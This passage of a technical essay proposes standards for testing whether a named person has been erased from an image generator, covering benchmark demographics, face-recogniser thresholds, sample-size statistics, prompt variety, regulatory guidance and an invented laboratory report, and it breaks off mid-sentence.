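Lu and colleagues published the names of all 200 people in the MACE benchmark, 100 to erase and 100 to keep. Going by public biographies, 12 of the 100 to erase are Black or have a Black parent, including Barack Obama, Octavia Spencer and Idris Elba. Zayn Malik, whose father is British Pakistani, seems to be the only person in that group with a South Asian background. The best-known people of East Asian descent, Jackie Chan, Bruce Lee, George Takei and Kim Jong Un, are all in the group to keep.

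The benchmark can therefore give some idea of how well a generator preserves East Asian celebrities, but almost no idea of how well a developer can erase them. It could give rough results for Black celebrities. A method that failed completely on all 12 Black celebrities could still score 12% if it worked perfectly on the other 88 people.

Smaller tests use a less varied set of people. Lu and colleagues appear to have taken names from the start of an alphabetical list. Their ten-person version runs from Adam Driver to Anne Hathaway. Nine of the ten are white American or British actors, and the tenth is the Brazilian model Adriana Lima. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists its training prompts for Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt, who are also white American actors.

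The benchmark's 99% rule could hide differences between demographic groups. If the detector is worse at recognising one group, fewer people from that group will qualify, and those who do will be the easiest to recognise. The list also reflects whom GIPHY users wanted to see.

The score can also depend on how many people from each demographic group are on the classifier's list. Suppose a list has 500 white women and five East Asian women, and the classifier always gives a stranger the name of a random person from her own group. After a perfect erasure, a white replacement face would get the target's name 0.2% of the time, but an East Asian one would get it 20% of the time. Real classifiers are less crude, but a first-choice score has the same weakness whenever a group has few names.

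For *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) built a more balanced list. They randomly sampled 300 of the GIPHY detector's 2,300 names, removed people whom Stable Diffusion could not generate reliably, and chose 50 of the rest, taking gender and ethnicity into account. They also reviewed 19 earlier erasure methods and benchmarks and found that only the UCE paper had measured gender or ethnic bias. EMMA's own bias score measures whom a generator depicts after an erasure when the prompt names nobody, not how well the erasure worked for each group.

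We found no erasure study that reports success rates by ethnic group, though one may exist. The closest work we found is *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026), which examines how making CLIP forget a whole demographic group affects other groups, a different problem from erasing one named person. Researchers who have run the MACE or EMMA tests could calculate results by group from their existing pictures, although the figures for small groups would be uncertain.

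### Separate thresholds

A tester could give each group its own threshold, so that 1% of strangers match in every group. The threshold in the earlier example was about 0.21. If strangers in another group scored 0.03 higher on average, with the same spread, about 2.9% of them would match at that threshold. Raising that group's threshold to 0.24 would bring the rate back to 1%.

Separate thresholds could be unfair to the target person, because the software might miss more pictures of her. If degraded likenesses average 0.35 in both groups, the higher threshold reduces the share that match from 87% to 81%. If her group's likenesses also score 0.03 higher, the share stays at 87%. The tester would need to measure how likenesses score in each group before using separate thresholds.

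Wired reported in 2018 that Gfycat, a GIF company unrelated to GIPHY, used a stricter threshold for Asian faces. This made sense for a company that wanted to avoid misnaming celebrities, but in an erasure test the same rule could miss likenesses of Asian people.

Separate thresholds also require a demographic label for everyone. Geradts considers separate calibrations impractical in casework because someone would have to know and verify the suspect's group, and because demographic labels would enter the calculation of evidence. Separate calibrations also did not improve overall accuracy in the study. Establishing the person's group is easier in an erasure test, since the target person can usually say how she describes herself.

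But many people don't fit a single group. Obama had a Kenyan father and a white American mother, and there is no obvious reason to use one group's threshold for him rather than the other's. A threshold halfway between the two would be a guess about how his face scores.

Using a different threshold for each ethnic group is also objectionable in principle, because two pictures with the same similarity score could count as a match for one person and not for another. ISO calls this "differential treatment". A shared threshold arguably treats people unequally too, because it gives them different error rates. That is a good reason to measure the difference, but it doesn't require the tester to define a match differently for each ethnic group.

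NIST suggests using one threshold for everyone and setting it for the group with the most false matches. This protects people from false accusations, which is the main concern when the police or a shop search a database. It is poor advice for testing erasure, because the software would miss more likenesses in every group.

### Normalising the scores

Adjusting the scores, as S-norm does, needs no demographic labels. Top-100 T-norm, the version that worked best on Geradts's simulated video, adjusts only for the questioned picture. The tester compares that picture with 600 faces of mixed origin and keeps the 100 highest scores. The tester then subtracts the mean of those 100 scores from the picture's score against the reference photograph, and divides the result by their standard deviation.

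On the simulated video, this reduced the LR gap between the extreme groups from about 5.6-fold to 2.3-fold. The ratio of the highest group's FMR to the lowest's fell from 33 to 12. The overall rate of misses (FNMR) also fell, from 53% to 30%. On the clean scenes, the LR gap narrowed only from about 3.9-fold to 3.0-fold.

Normalisation did not reduce the difference between women and men on the synthetic faces, and slightly increased it on BFW. It also made likelihood ratios less reliable on Geradts's real surveillance images, so a tester would have to check it on generated images before relying on it.

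Control people correct for demographic differences more directly if they resemble the target person in ancestry, sex and age. If the target has mixed ancestry, the control people can have similar backgrounds, so nobody has to assign her to one category. If the altered generator replaces her with people from another group, the tester should add control people from that group too.

A low match rate for a Black or South Asian woman could mean that the erasure worked or that the software is worse at recognising her in generated pictures. Control people only show how often strangers match her. To separate these explanations, testers also need to measure how often the software misses known likenesses of people from her group, including degraded ones.

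## How many images, from which prompts, are enough

If an altered generator still draws the target person in one picture out of 100, a test of 50 pictures will miss her about 60% of the time. A clean result therefore means little unless the reader knows how many pictures the tester made and from which prompts.

### No matches in N pictures

Let p be the chance that a picture matches the target person. If the pictures are independent of one another, the chance that none of N pictures matches is (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester then looks for the highest p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

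(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If none of N generated images shows the person, the 95% upper limit on the rate p at which the generator still produces their likeness is the value that solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. At any higher rate, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

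| Pictures, none matching | 95% upper limit | Shortcut, 3/N |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If the match rate were at the 1.2% limit, somebody who made 100 pictures would have a 70% chance of getting at least one match.

The limit also depends on the confidence level. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which cover face and fingerprint logins, require only 80% confidence, which changes the shortcut to 1.61/N. At that level, a clean test of 25 gives a limit of 6.4%, compared with 12% at 95% confidence.

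The calculation works only if the tester chooses N in advance and reports every picture. At a true match rate of 5%, a batch of 25 pictures contains no matches 28% of the time. A developer who ran four batches would have a 73% chance of getting at least one without a match, and could report only that one.

### One person or ten

Farashah and colleagues tested each method on 25 pictures for each of ten erased celebrities, 250 in total. If none had matched, the upper limit on the average match rate would have been 1.2%. The limit for any one celebrity would have been 11.3%, because only 25 of the pictures were for that person.

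The same applies to Tok's best result, in which none of the 720 pictures, 24 for each of 30 people, matched the target person. Pooling all the pictures gives a limit of 0.4%, but the limit for each person is 11.7%. The pooled limit suits a claim about how well a method works on average, but someone who asked a developer to erase her needs the limit for her own pictures.

Pooling matters more because erasure works better on some people than on others. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, using about 10,000 prompts for each of ten celebrities. They erased one person at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked the pictures with the GIPHY detector. The table introduces two methods, AC, which trains the generator to treat a celebrity's name like "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman", and Receler, which trains a small add-on with much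 the same goal as ESD. The figures are the percentage of pictures in which the detector recognised the person.

| Person | Unaltered | ESD | AC | Receler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 73.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Emma Watson | 72.8 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Taylor Swift | 73.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Elon Musk | 59.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Average of all ten | 62.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

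ESD left DiCaprio recognisable more than four times as often as Swift, although the unaltered generator drew both about equally well. On average, Receler left people recognisable a tenth as often as ESD, but ESD was better at erasing Musk. Chance can't explain such gaps in samples this large. It could with only 25 pictures of each person, because a single match would change a person's rate by four percentage points.

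Even a reported rate of 0.0% may include a few matches. The results for Watson have three decimal places, so up to four matches in 10,000 pictures would still appear as 0.000.

### Pictures from the same prompt

Five pictures from the prompt "a portrait of Emma Stone" differ only in their starting noise. If an edit to the model removes her likeness from one, it will probably remove it from the other four, so the five pictures are not five independent tests.

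Tok's experiment used source photographs in place of prompts, with eight attempts for each. With the nearest replacement face, about 52% of the resulting pictures matched the target person. If the pictures had been independent, practically every photograph would have given at least one match, but only two thirds did. The erasure must have worked every time for the other third and failed nearly every time for some of the rest.

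Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a tester makes m pictures from each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pictures from the same prompt, then N pictures are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 250 pictures of one person, with 50 from each of five prompts, a clean result gives these limits:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent pictures | 95% upper limit |
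|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

A clean test gives no information about ρ, because all the results are the same. The tester can avoid the problem by making one picture from each of 250 prompts, but the prompts have to be substantially different. If only the colour of her dress changes from one prompt to the next, they may well succeed or fail together.

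### The rules for biometric tests

Laboratories that test fingerprint and face recognition systems have the same difficulty with volunteers. The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 19795-1. Standards Australia's identical edition, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2022), lists in its contents an annex on test size, with a "Rule of 3", a "Rule of 30" and methods for repeated attempts by the same person.

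The Rule of 3 is the 3/N shortcut. An older guide, *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, notes that 300 independent comparisons without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 1%. It calls both rules over-optimistic, because ten samples from each of 100 people provide less information than one sample from each of 1,000. It advises recruiting as many people as practicable, and only then collecting enough samples from each to satisfy the rules. The equivalent in an erasure test is to write as many different prompts as possible before adding more starting noises.

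Under the Rule of 30, which applies when there are some matches, a tester needs at least 30 matches to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. That takes about 750 pictures at a match rate of 4%, and 3,000 at 1%. Eleven matches are enough to get within 50%. GLoCE's rate of 5.2% in the test by Farashah and colleagues was based on 13 matching pictures, so the true average could easily be from about 3% to 8%, even if the pictures were independent.

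When pictures are not independent, the FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to use bootstrapping. The laboratory draws people at random from its own volunteers, allowing repeats, then draws attempts at random from each person and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times and uses the spread of the results to set the limit. For a claim about one erased person, the tester would draw prompts first and then pictures from each prompt. Bootstrapping can't help when a test finds no matches, because every new sample will also have none. In that case laboratories go back to the Rule of 3.

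### Correcting for the judge's errors

These limits apply to the rate at which the software reports a match, but the target person cares how often her face appears. Rearranging the earlier formula for the matches that a judge reports gives

true rate = (observed rate − FMR) / (1 − FMR − FNMR)

Suppose the judge matches 4% of the pictures to the person and its false match rate is 1%. The estimated true rate is 3.7% if the judge misses 17% of likenesses and 5.5% if it misses 44%. The commercial system in Geradts's study had roughly these miss rates on simulated camera stills and video, although at a stricter threshold.

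Correcting the rate also widens the margin of error. If the 4% came from ten matches in 250 independent pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate is about 1.9% to 7.2%. At an FNMR of 44%, the corrected interval is about 2% to 11%, even if the tester knows the two error rates exactly.

A test that finds no matches also needs correcting, because the judge can miss likenesses. A safe correction is to ignore false matches and divide the upper limit by the share of likenesses the judge finds. With no matches in 250 pictures, the limit rises from 1.2% to 2.1% if the judge misses 44% of likenesses, and to 12% if it misses 90%.

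Moon and colleagues' results may need a similar correction. The detector recognised the celebrities in only 62.8% of the unaltered generator's pictures. If every picture was a good likeness, the detector missed about 37% of them, and ESD's average of 8.5% would correspond to about 13.5%. If the generator failed to draw the person in the rest, no correction is needed. Someone would have to look at a sample of the pictures to find out.

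The formula sometimes gives a negative estimate of the true rate, as when 0.5% of the pictures match and the FMR is supposed to be 1%. That may be chance, or strangers may match less often in these pictures than in the photographs used to measure the FMR.

### Comparing with control people

At an FMR of 1%, even a perfect erasure would produce about 30 chance matches in 3,000 pictures. If a tester found none, the most likely explanation would be that the judge worked differently on these pictures than it had during calibration. A rule that allows no matches also gives developers a reason to make fewer pictures, since a perfect erasure would pass 78% of the time with 25 pictures but almost never with 3,000.

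A better test is to put control people's names into the same prompts and count how often the resulting faces match the target person. If 3,000 pictures made with the target's name give 33 matches and 3,000 made with a control person's name give 30, there is little sign that the generator still draws the target.

Chance matches still make the test less precise. Even if both sets of 3,000 images gave 30 matches, the tester could only rule out an excess of more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the judge never made false matches and found no matches in 3,000 images, the limit would be 0.1%. A human can recover some of that precision by checking the 60 matching pictures without knowing which set each came from, which takes a few minutes, while checking all 6,000 would take days.

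Several control people are better than one, because a single control's name may produce faces that look unusually similar or dissimilar to the target's. With 19 control people there are 20 sets of pictures, including the target's. If the generator has kept nothing specific to her and the controls are suitable, her set has a one in 20 chance of containing the most matches. This comparison works whatever the FMR is, and whether or not pictures from the same prompt are independent, as long as every set uses the same prompts.

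### A likelihood ratio for the whole generator

A likelihood ratio can combine all the pictures into one measure of the evidence. Let a be the match rate of a generator that still leaks the target person's face, and b the rate for control people. For k matches in N independent pictures,

LR = (a/b)ᵏ × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))ᴺ⁻ᵏ

With a leak of 5%, a chance rate of 1% and 50 pictures, the results are:

| Matches in 50 pictures | LR | Which rate it favours |
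|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | The chance rate, by about 8 |
| 1 | 0.66 | The chance rate, by about 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | The leak, by about 3.5 |
| 3 | 18 | The leak, by about 18 |

One match is slight evidence that the erasure worked. Two matches are weak evidence of a leak, but not enough to convince someone who had good reason to expect the erasure to work.

The number of pictures needed also depends on the size of the leak the tester wants to detect. Finding no matches in 50 pictures is about 8 times as likely at the chance rate as with a 5% leak, but only 1.7 times as likely as with a 2% leak. If the erasure has worked, reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 takes about 190 pictures on average against a 5% leak and nearly 1,500 against a 2% leak.

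The formula treats every match as equally strong evidence. A tester with a well-calibrated recogniser can use the similarity scores instead. Either way, the calculation will overstate the evidence if many of the pictures come from the same few prompts.

### The best of several attempts

People who use image generators rarely stop at one picture. They make several and keep the best, so someone who wants a likeness of the target person needs only one success. If each picture has a 5% chance of showing her, the chance of at least one likeness in eight independent attempts is

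1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

A tester can make eight pictures from each prompt, each with different starting noise, and count the prompts that produce at least one match to the target person. This count describes the risk to that person better than the average match rate does. It also accounts for prompts whose pictures match or fail to match together.

Chance matches accumulate in the same way. At an FMR of 1%, a stranger's pictures have an 8% chance of giving at least one match in eight attempts and a 26% chance in 30. The tester therefore has to give control people the same number of attempts. For the same reason, readers can't compare a worst case over eight attempts with one over 30.

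### Descriptions in place of names

These calculations apply only to the kinds of prompt that the tester sampled. If every prompt contained Emma Stone's name, 10,000 pictures that don't show her would give a very low upper limit on how often prompts with her name produce her likeness, but no limit for prompts that describe her without naming her.

EMMA, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, includes such descriptions. It tests each of its 50 celebrities with their plain name, ten made-up words that attach something to the name (such as "confidentTaylorSwift"), and five short and five long descriptions that omit the name. Each prompt produces 30 pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the GIPHY detector still recognised the celebrity. All the methods altered Stable Diffusion 1.4.

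| Generator | Name | Name with a prefix | Short description | Long description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 89.7 | 75.3 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| AC | 29.0 | 32.7 | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| MACE | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| UCE | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The descriptions barely test erasure, because even the unaltered generator rarely produced the celebrities from them. On the short descriptions, the unaltered generator would have scored 96% for erasing celebrities.

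The descriptions are clear enough for human readers. Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to choose the right person from five names, two of them similar to the correct one, and the speakers were right on 93% of the celebrity descriptions they saw. The weakness seems to lie in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can't connect a sentence about someone's career to that person. A newer generator that processes language better may be able to, and the same prompts would then be a much harder test.

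If the unaltered generator can produce an object from a description, that description may still produce it after the object is erased. After MACE erased an object, its plain name brought it back in only 1.4% of pictures, but a long description brought it back in 29.5%. A tester should therefore run descriptions of the target person on the unaltered generator first and keep those that produce the person fairly often.

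Oddly, the detector recognised celebrities from short descriptions more than twice as often after erasure with AC as before it. When the prompt named the celebrities, they were still recognisable in 29.0% of AC's pictures in EMMA, but in only 2.2% in Moon and colleagues' test. Moon and colleagues trained AC for 400 steps, whereas EMMA lists 110, and the two tests used different prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion. More pictures would have made each figure more precise but would not have reduced the difference between them.

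EMMA's gender bias score compares pictures of "a person" with pictures of men and of women. A positive score means the pictures of "a person" look more like those of men. After celebrity erasures, the score rose from 0.005 to 0.012 with ESD and to 0.010 with MACE, but fell to 0.002 with UCE. The paper's text describes ESD as consistently increasing ethnic bias, but in the paper's table, ESD's scores after celebrity erasures fall from 0.031 to 0.024 for Black people and from 0.021 to 0.017 for Asian people. These changes are all small, but a larger shift would change which strangers appear, so the tester should generate the control pictures with the altered generator.

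### Thousands of prompts in several languages

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark covers 33 concepts, including the ten celebrities, with 16,000 prompts for each. About 10,000 are ordinary English prompts. To write them, a language model lists 15 things that could vary in a picture of the person, such as clothing, surroundings and facial expression, then combines up to three of them in each prompt. One prompt describes Ariana Grande leaning against a sports car with her hair blowing in the wind. Another 5,000 prompts are translations of 1,000 English ones into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and the last 1,000 come from software that searches for text with a meaning close to the person's name.

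Translation made little difference to most methods. ESD's rate was 7.1% on the translated prompts, slightly lower than in English, and UCE's stayed at 0.1%. But AC's rose from 2.2% to 12.8%, so a test in English alone would have missed most of its failures. This may be because AC learned to replace the celebrity only in sentences resembling its English training prompts.

These European languages all write "Taylor Swift" with the same letters, so translation changes the rest of the prompt but usually not her name. A prompt in Japanese or Arabic would spell her name differently and might get past an edit that targets the English spelling. That test is useful only if the generator could draw her from that spelling before the erasure.

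The published example prompts for Ariana Grande all contain her name. There are many of them, but they mainly test whether her name still produces her, not whether any ordinary text does. A tester who uses different kinds of prompt also needs to report the results for each kind separately. If 5% of 1,000 prompts with a name produce a match, adding 9,000 descriptions that didn't produce the person even before the erasure would lower the overall rate to 0.5%.

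### Groups, styles and video

A picture of a crowd is more likely than a portrait to produce a false match, because the judge checks several faces. At an FMR of 1%, a scene with five strangers has a 4.9% chance of at least one false match. Group scenes can also lead to more missed likenesses, because their faces are smaller and Ren and colleagues found lower similarity scores on small faces. The tester should score every face in the picture, and the scenes for the control people should contain about as many faces.

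Style mainly affects how often the judge misses the person. A judge that recognises nearly every photograph of Emma Stone may miss half of her oil portraits, so the two styles need separate corrections. Each style also needs its own sample. To show that the match rate is below 1% in each of five styles, a tester needs about 300 pictures with no match in each, or 1,500 in total. Adding three languages and four kinds of prompt makes 60 combinations and 18,000 pictures, which is not much more than the 16,000 prompts that Moon and colleagues used for each celebrity.

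Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so testers should count clips rather than frames. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, but it's closer to one picture than to 120 independent ones. Testers could count a clip as a match if any frame matches, because viewers may recognise the target person from one clear second of her face. They would need to apply the same rule to clips of control people, since a longer clip also gives a stranger more chances to match briefly.

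### Why sampling can't rule out a deliberate search

Testing a random sample of prompts puts a limit on how often people who write similar prompts will get a match, but not on how well the single most effective prompt works, because the sample may not include it. Stable Diffusion accepts up to 75 tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which allows more than 10³⁵⁰ different prompts. If ten million randomly chosen prompts gave no match, the limit would be about three in ten million, so a vast number of prompts could still produce the target person. Someone searching for those prompts would use software that tries a prompt, measures how close the result came, and chooses the next one based on that measurement instead of at random.

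The two kinds of result differ widely for UCE. In Moon and colleagues' test, celebrities erased with UCE were still recognisable in 0.1% of roughly 100,000 pictures from ordinary prompts. The text search by Farashah and colleagues brought back celebrities erased with UCE 76% of the time. The two teams used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, and Farashah and colleagues erased ten people at once, but these differences probably don't explain most of the gap.

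A failed search for prompts that restore a person is also limited evidence of erasure. The 1,000 search-generated prompts in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark restored celebrities erased with UCE only 0.1% of the time, and the rate stayed below 5% for all seven methods. But the 76% from a stronger search suggests that UCE, at least, is not robust to such attacks on celebrities, although Moon and colleagues describe every method as robust to them.

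Biometric testers measure ordinary errors separately from resistance to deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO, 2021) does not cover people who deliberately try to subvert a system. The FIDO Alliance measures its false accept rate on people who make no effort to pass as somebody else, and warns that this rate does not measure resistance to a dedicated attack. Its laboratories test that separately with six simpler and eight harder kinds of fake, such as a copy of someone's face or fingerprint. The success rate for each kind must stay below the limit, so a product can fail because of one kind even if it stops the other 13.

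## What a report should show before claiming a person is erased

No data protection authority or standards body appears to have published a test that a developer must pass before claiming to have erased someone from an image generator. The twelve requirements below are a proposal. They adapt practices from erasure research, biometric testing and forensic face comparison to a claim about one person. The developer or tester should:

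1. State the exact claim, the version of the generator and the kinds of input the claim covers, because a generator that ignores a name may still respond to a description or a photograph.
2. Compare the pictures with photographs of the target person that played no part in the erasure, because an edit can work on the photographs behind it and fail on others.
3. Use at least two judges, including one that the developer did not use in the erasure, because the edit may have adapted the pictures to the recogniser that guided it.
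4. Fix the threshold before the test and check that it catches known likenesses from the unaltered generator, because a threshold chosen afterwards can give almost any result.
5. Run the same prompts for control people, to show how many matches arise by chance.
6. Give the target person's own results, because an average can hide a complete failure on one person.
7. Count pictures without a detected face separately, because they are weak evidence that the likeness has gone.
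8. Give the judge's false match and false non-match rates for the person's demographic group, because the two errors push the result in opposite directions.
9. Give an upper limit on how often the likeness may still appear, because a clean test of 25 pictures is much weaker evidence than a clean test of 1,000.
10. Try to recover the likeness before making any claim beyond ordinary prompts, because ordinary prompts can't show what a determined user could do.
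11. Ask people to review the highest-scoring pictures without knowing where each came from, because software can miss a likeness that a friend would notice.
12. Repeat the test after every update to the generator, because later changes can undo an erasure.

Erasing another person also counts as an update to the generator. *An Empirical Exploration of Continual Unlearning for Image Generation* applied popular erasure methods to one request after another. After only a few requests, the generators had lost much of what they were supposed to keep and produced degraded pictures. The paper attributes this to the weights drifting further from the original with each edit. *ROVER* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the changes that erase one person conflict with those that erase another. If a generator passes a test for one person in March and its developer erases 20 more people by June,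 the developer therefore needs new results for the first person too.

Researchers already do much of this, though rarely all in one study. Tok used held-out photographs, a second recogniser and a threshold fixed in advance, but gave no match rate for the unaltered generator. Moon and colleagues reported each celebrity's results separately, but used only the GIPHY detector to recognise them. Wei and colleagues tested descriptions as well as names, and Farashah and colleagues counted the pictures without a face.

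### The Genμ challenges

In 2025, researchers ran the Genμ Challenge, a public competition to remove concepts from image generators, as part of a workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV. Teams started with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a list of concepts to remove. According to the challenge's website, they could submit 20 generators with one concept removed from each, one generator with several concepts removed at once, or one with several removed in sequence.

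Vatsa (2025), in *Join us for the Genμ Challenge on Generative Machine Unlearning*, invited teams to remove "a particular object, identity, or style". The published baseline results cover 20 objects, animals, styles, scenes and actions, such as a golf ball, a blue jay, Monet's style and dancing, but no specific person.

The U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* (2025) divides the test concepts into those to forget, unrelated ones to keep and closely related ones to keep. If a team erases golden retrievers, for example, the generator should still draw other breeds of dog. The main score, ERR, is a harmonic mean of five averages:

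ERR = 5 / (1/F + 1/U + 1/C + 1/E + 1/A)

F measures how well the generator suppresses the erased concepts. U and C measure how well it still draws unrelated and closely related concepts. E and A measure how well it resists prompts meant to bring the erased concepts back. E uses engineered prompts, which refer to a concept indirectly, and A uses adversarial prompts.

A method that scored 0.95 on four of these five parts and 0.50 on the fifth would get an ERR of about 0.81, whether it did badly on adversarial prompts or on closely related concepts. Someone who has supposedly been erased therefore needs to see all five scores. Ties go to the team that changed the weights least, but a small change isn't evidence that the generator has lost a concept.

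Teams first scored their own generators with the organisers' script and uploaded the results to a leaderboard. After technical problems with the leaderboard, the organisers said they would consider only generators that teams sent to them directly. An evaluation committee was then to test these generators, including on the concepts they should have kept.

*Genμ* (Thakral, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark and baseline results for existing methods. Of these methods, FADE, whose lead author also helped organise the challenge, scored highest, with between 0.563 and 0.625 on the 20 concepts. ESD and two other methods scored between 0.367 and 0.524. The organisers promise on the challenge website to announce the winning teams, but they don't name any there.

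A 2026 edition of the challenge is harder to trace. The September conference listing, ECCV's *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)* (2026), has "Challenge" in its title but gives no task or results. Masi (2026), in *Paper at COLM 2026 & organizing the 3rd U&Me workshop at ECCV'26!*, announced the workshop in July without mentioning a competition. Another workshop that summer, CVPR's *Machine Unlearning for Vision (MUV)* (2026), had only talks and papers.

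Genμ comes closest to the proposal on recovery tests, because two of its five scores measure resistance to prompts that try to restore a concept. It also specifies the generator and the kinds of prompt it uses, and the committee's review is a step towards independent testing. Its published rules do not require an upper limit, a second judge or blind human review. Reference photographs, control people and demographic error rates make little sense for golf balls, but organisers would have to add them before using the benchmark for people.

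### Guidance from regulators

The nearest official guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which covers when a developer may call a whole AI model anonymous. That is a broader claim than having erased one person, but it requires much the same proof. Under the opinion, a data protection authority should look for evidence that nobody can extract personal data from the model by reasonable means, and that the model's outputs don't relate to people in the training data.

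Several of the proposed requirements have a counterpart in the opinion. The likelihood of obtaining personal data must be "insignificant" for any individual, so a good average across individuals is not enough. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. Authorities should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract. Passing a test against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The developer's records should ideally show who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results.

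The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and it says its list of evidence is neither compulsory nor complete. The list doesn't cover face recognisers, thresholds or control people. But if a developer can't document that its measures work, the authority may reject its claim of anonymity and also conclude that it has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, applies the right to erasure to trained models as well as training data, unless the model is anonymous (*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights*). According to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a developer may respond by retraining the model or adding filters, but must demonstrate that the solution is robust and effective. Since it allows filters, CNIL seems willing to accept suppression in some cases.

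The UK regulator, the ICO, has been less specific. When someone asked it for guidance on machine unlearning in a freedom of information request, it pointed to its general consultation response on generative AI and other published resources.

*Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025) questions the tests that developers already use. The EDPB commissioned this expert report, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the EDPB's position. One such test is membership inference, an attack meant to reveal whether a piece of data was in the training set. Testers often treat a success rate of about 50%, no better than guessing, as proof of deletion. But a well-built model may resist the attack even before the deletion, in which case the result proves nothing. The proposed check on the unaltered generator guards against the same mistake.

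Shrishak also notes that entirely different training data can produce models with similar weights, so similar weights can't prove which data a model learned from. Comparing the altered generator's weights with those of a retrained one therefore can't prove an erasure.

### An invented report

The person, the company and the numbers in this example are invented. A physiotherapist of Indian descent modelled for a stock-photo company as a student. The company trained an image generator on its own library, and the generator learned to draw her when given her name. She asks the company to erase her from the generator. The company produces a new version, 4.1, and hires a laboratory to test it. The published report calls her Person 17.

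The claim concerns ordinary English text prompts, since the generator doesn't accept photographs. The person being erased provides 12 photographs. The company uses six for the erasure, and the laboratory keeps the other six as references. The company uses ArcFace, a face recogniser, to guide the erasure, so the laboratory relies mainly on a different recogniser to check the generated images and uses ArcFace as a second check.

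Before testing version 4.1 on her name, the laboratory sets the main recogniser's threshold so that 1% of generated pictures of other women of similar age and ancestry match her. At the same threshold, only 0.4% of pictures of women from all backgrounds match her.

The laboratory also needs to know how many weakened likenesses the recogniser misses. The company supplies versions of the generator from partway through the erasure, and a panel of people who know her picks out 200 pictures from these versions that still look like her. The recogniser matches 174 of them, so its false non-match rate is 13% on weakened likenesses, compared with 5% on good likenesses from the unaltered generator.

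The laboratory then makes one picture from each of 1,000 varied prompts that name her. It makes another 300 pictures from stock-photo captions that don't name her but often produced her likeness before the erasure. It repeats both sets for 19 new control women, using their names or captions from other models' photographs.

| | Prompts with her name | Captions without her name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures | 1,000 | 300 |
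| Matches before the erasure | 640 | 96 |
| Matches after the erasure | 11 | 4 |
| Average matches for a control woman | 10 | 3 |
| Pictures without a detected face | 38 | 9 |
| Likenesses found by blind reviewers | 0 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on likenesses | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The control women's totals for the named prompts range from 5 to 16, so her 11 matches are unremarkable. ArcFace, with its own threshold, gives 8 matches for her and an average of 10 for the controls. If the laboratory had used the 0.4% rate for women from all backgrounds, it would have expected only 4 chance matches, and 11 would have looked like a leak.

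Five reviewers then look at every picture that scores above a lower threshold, set so that 5% of strangers' pictures exceed it. These include 52 pictures from the prompts with her name and 16 from the captions. The laboratory mixes them with high-scoring control pictures and 100 of the known likenesses, and counts a picture as a likeness if at least three reviewers recognise her. The reviewers recognise her in 85 of the 100 known likenesses but in none of the new pictures. They also find no likeness in the 47 pictures without a detected face.

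The limit has to allow for likenesses that this process misses. Of the 200 weakened likenesses, 188 (94%) scored high enough for review, and the reviewers recognised 85% of those they saw. The software and reviewers would therefore catch about 0.94 × 0.85, or 80%. Finding none in the 1,000 pictures for her name gives a limit of 0.30%, and dividing by 0.80 raises it to about 0.37%. For the 300 captions, the corrected limit is about 1.2%. These figures treat the 80% as exact. If the true share were 70%, the limit for her name would be 0.43%.

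The software alone would have given a limit of about 1% for her name, more than twice the limit reached with the reviewers' help. Eleven matches in 1,000 are compatible with a match rate of up to 1.8%. Subtracting the 1% chance rate leaves 0.8%, and correcting for missed likenesses raises that to about 1%.

Finally, the laboratory uses software with full access to the weights to search for text that makes version 4.1 produce Person 17's face again. The reviewers recognise her in 12 of 200 attempts, but they recognise a control woman, whom the generator never learned, in only 1 of 200. If the search only forced the generator to imitate a reference photograph, the two counts should be similar, so version 4.1 has probably retained something about Person 17's face. The laboratory does not test other languages or further training.

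This evidence could support any of three wordings, from narrow to broad:

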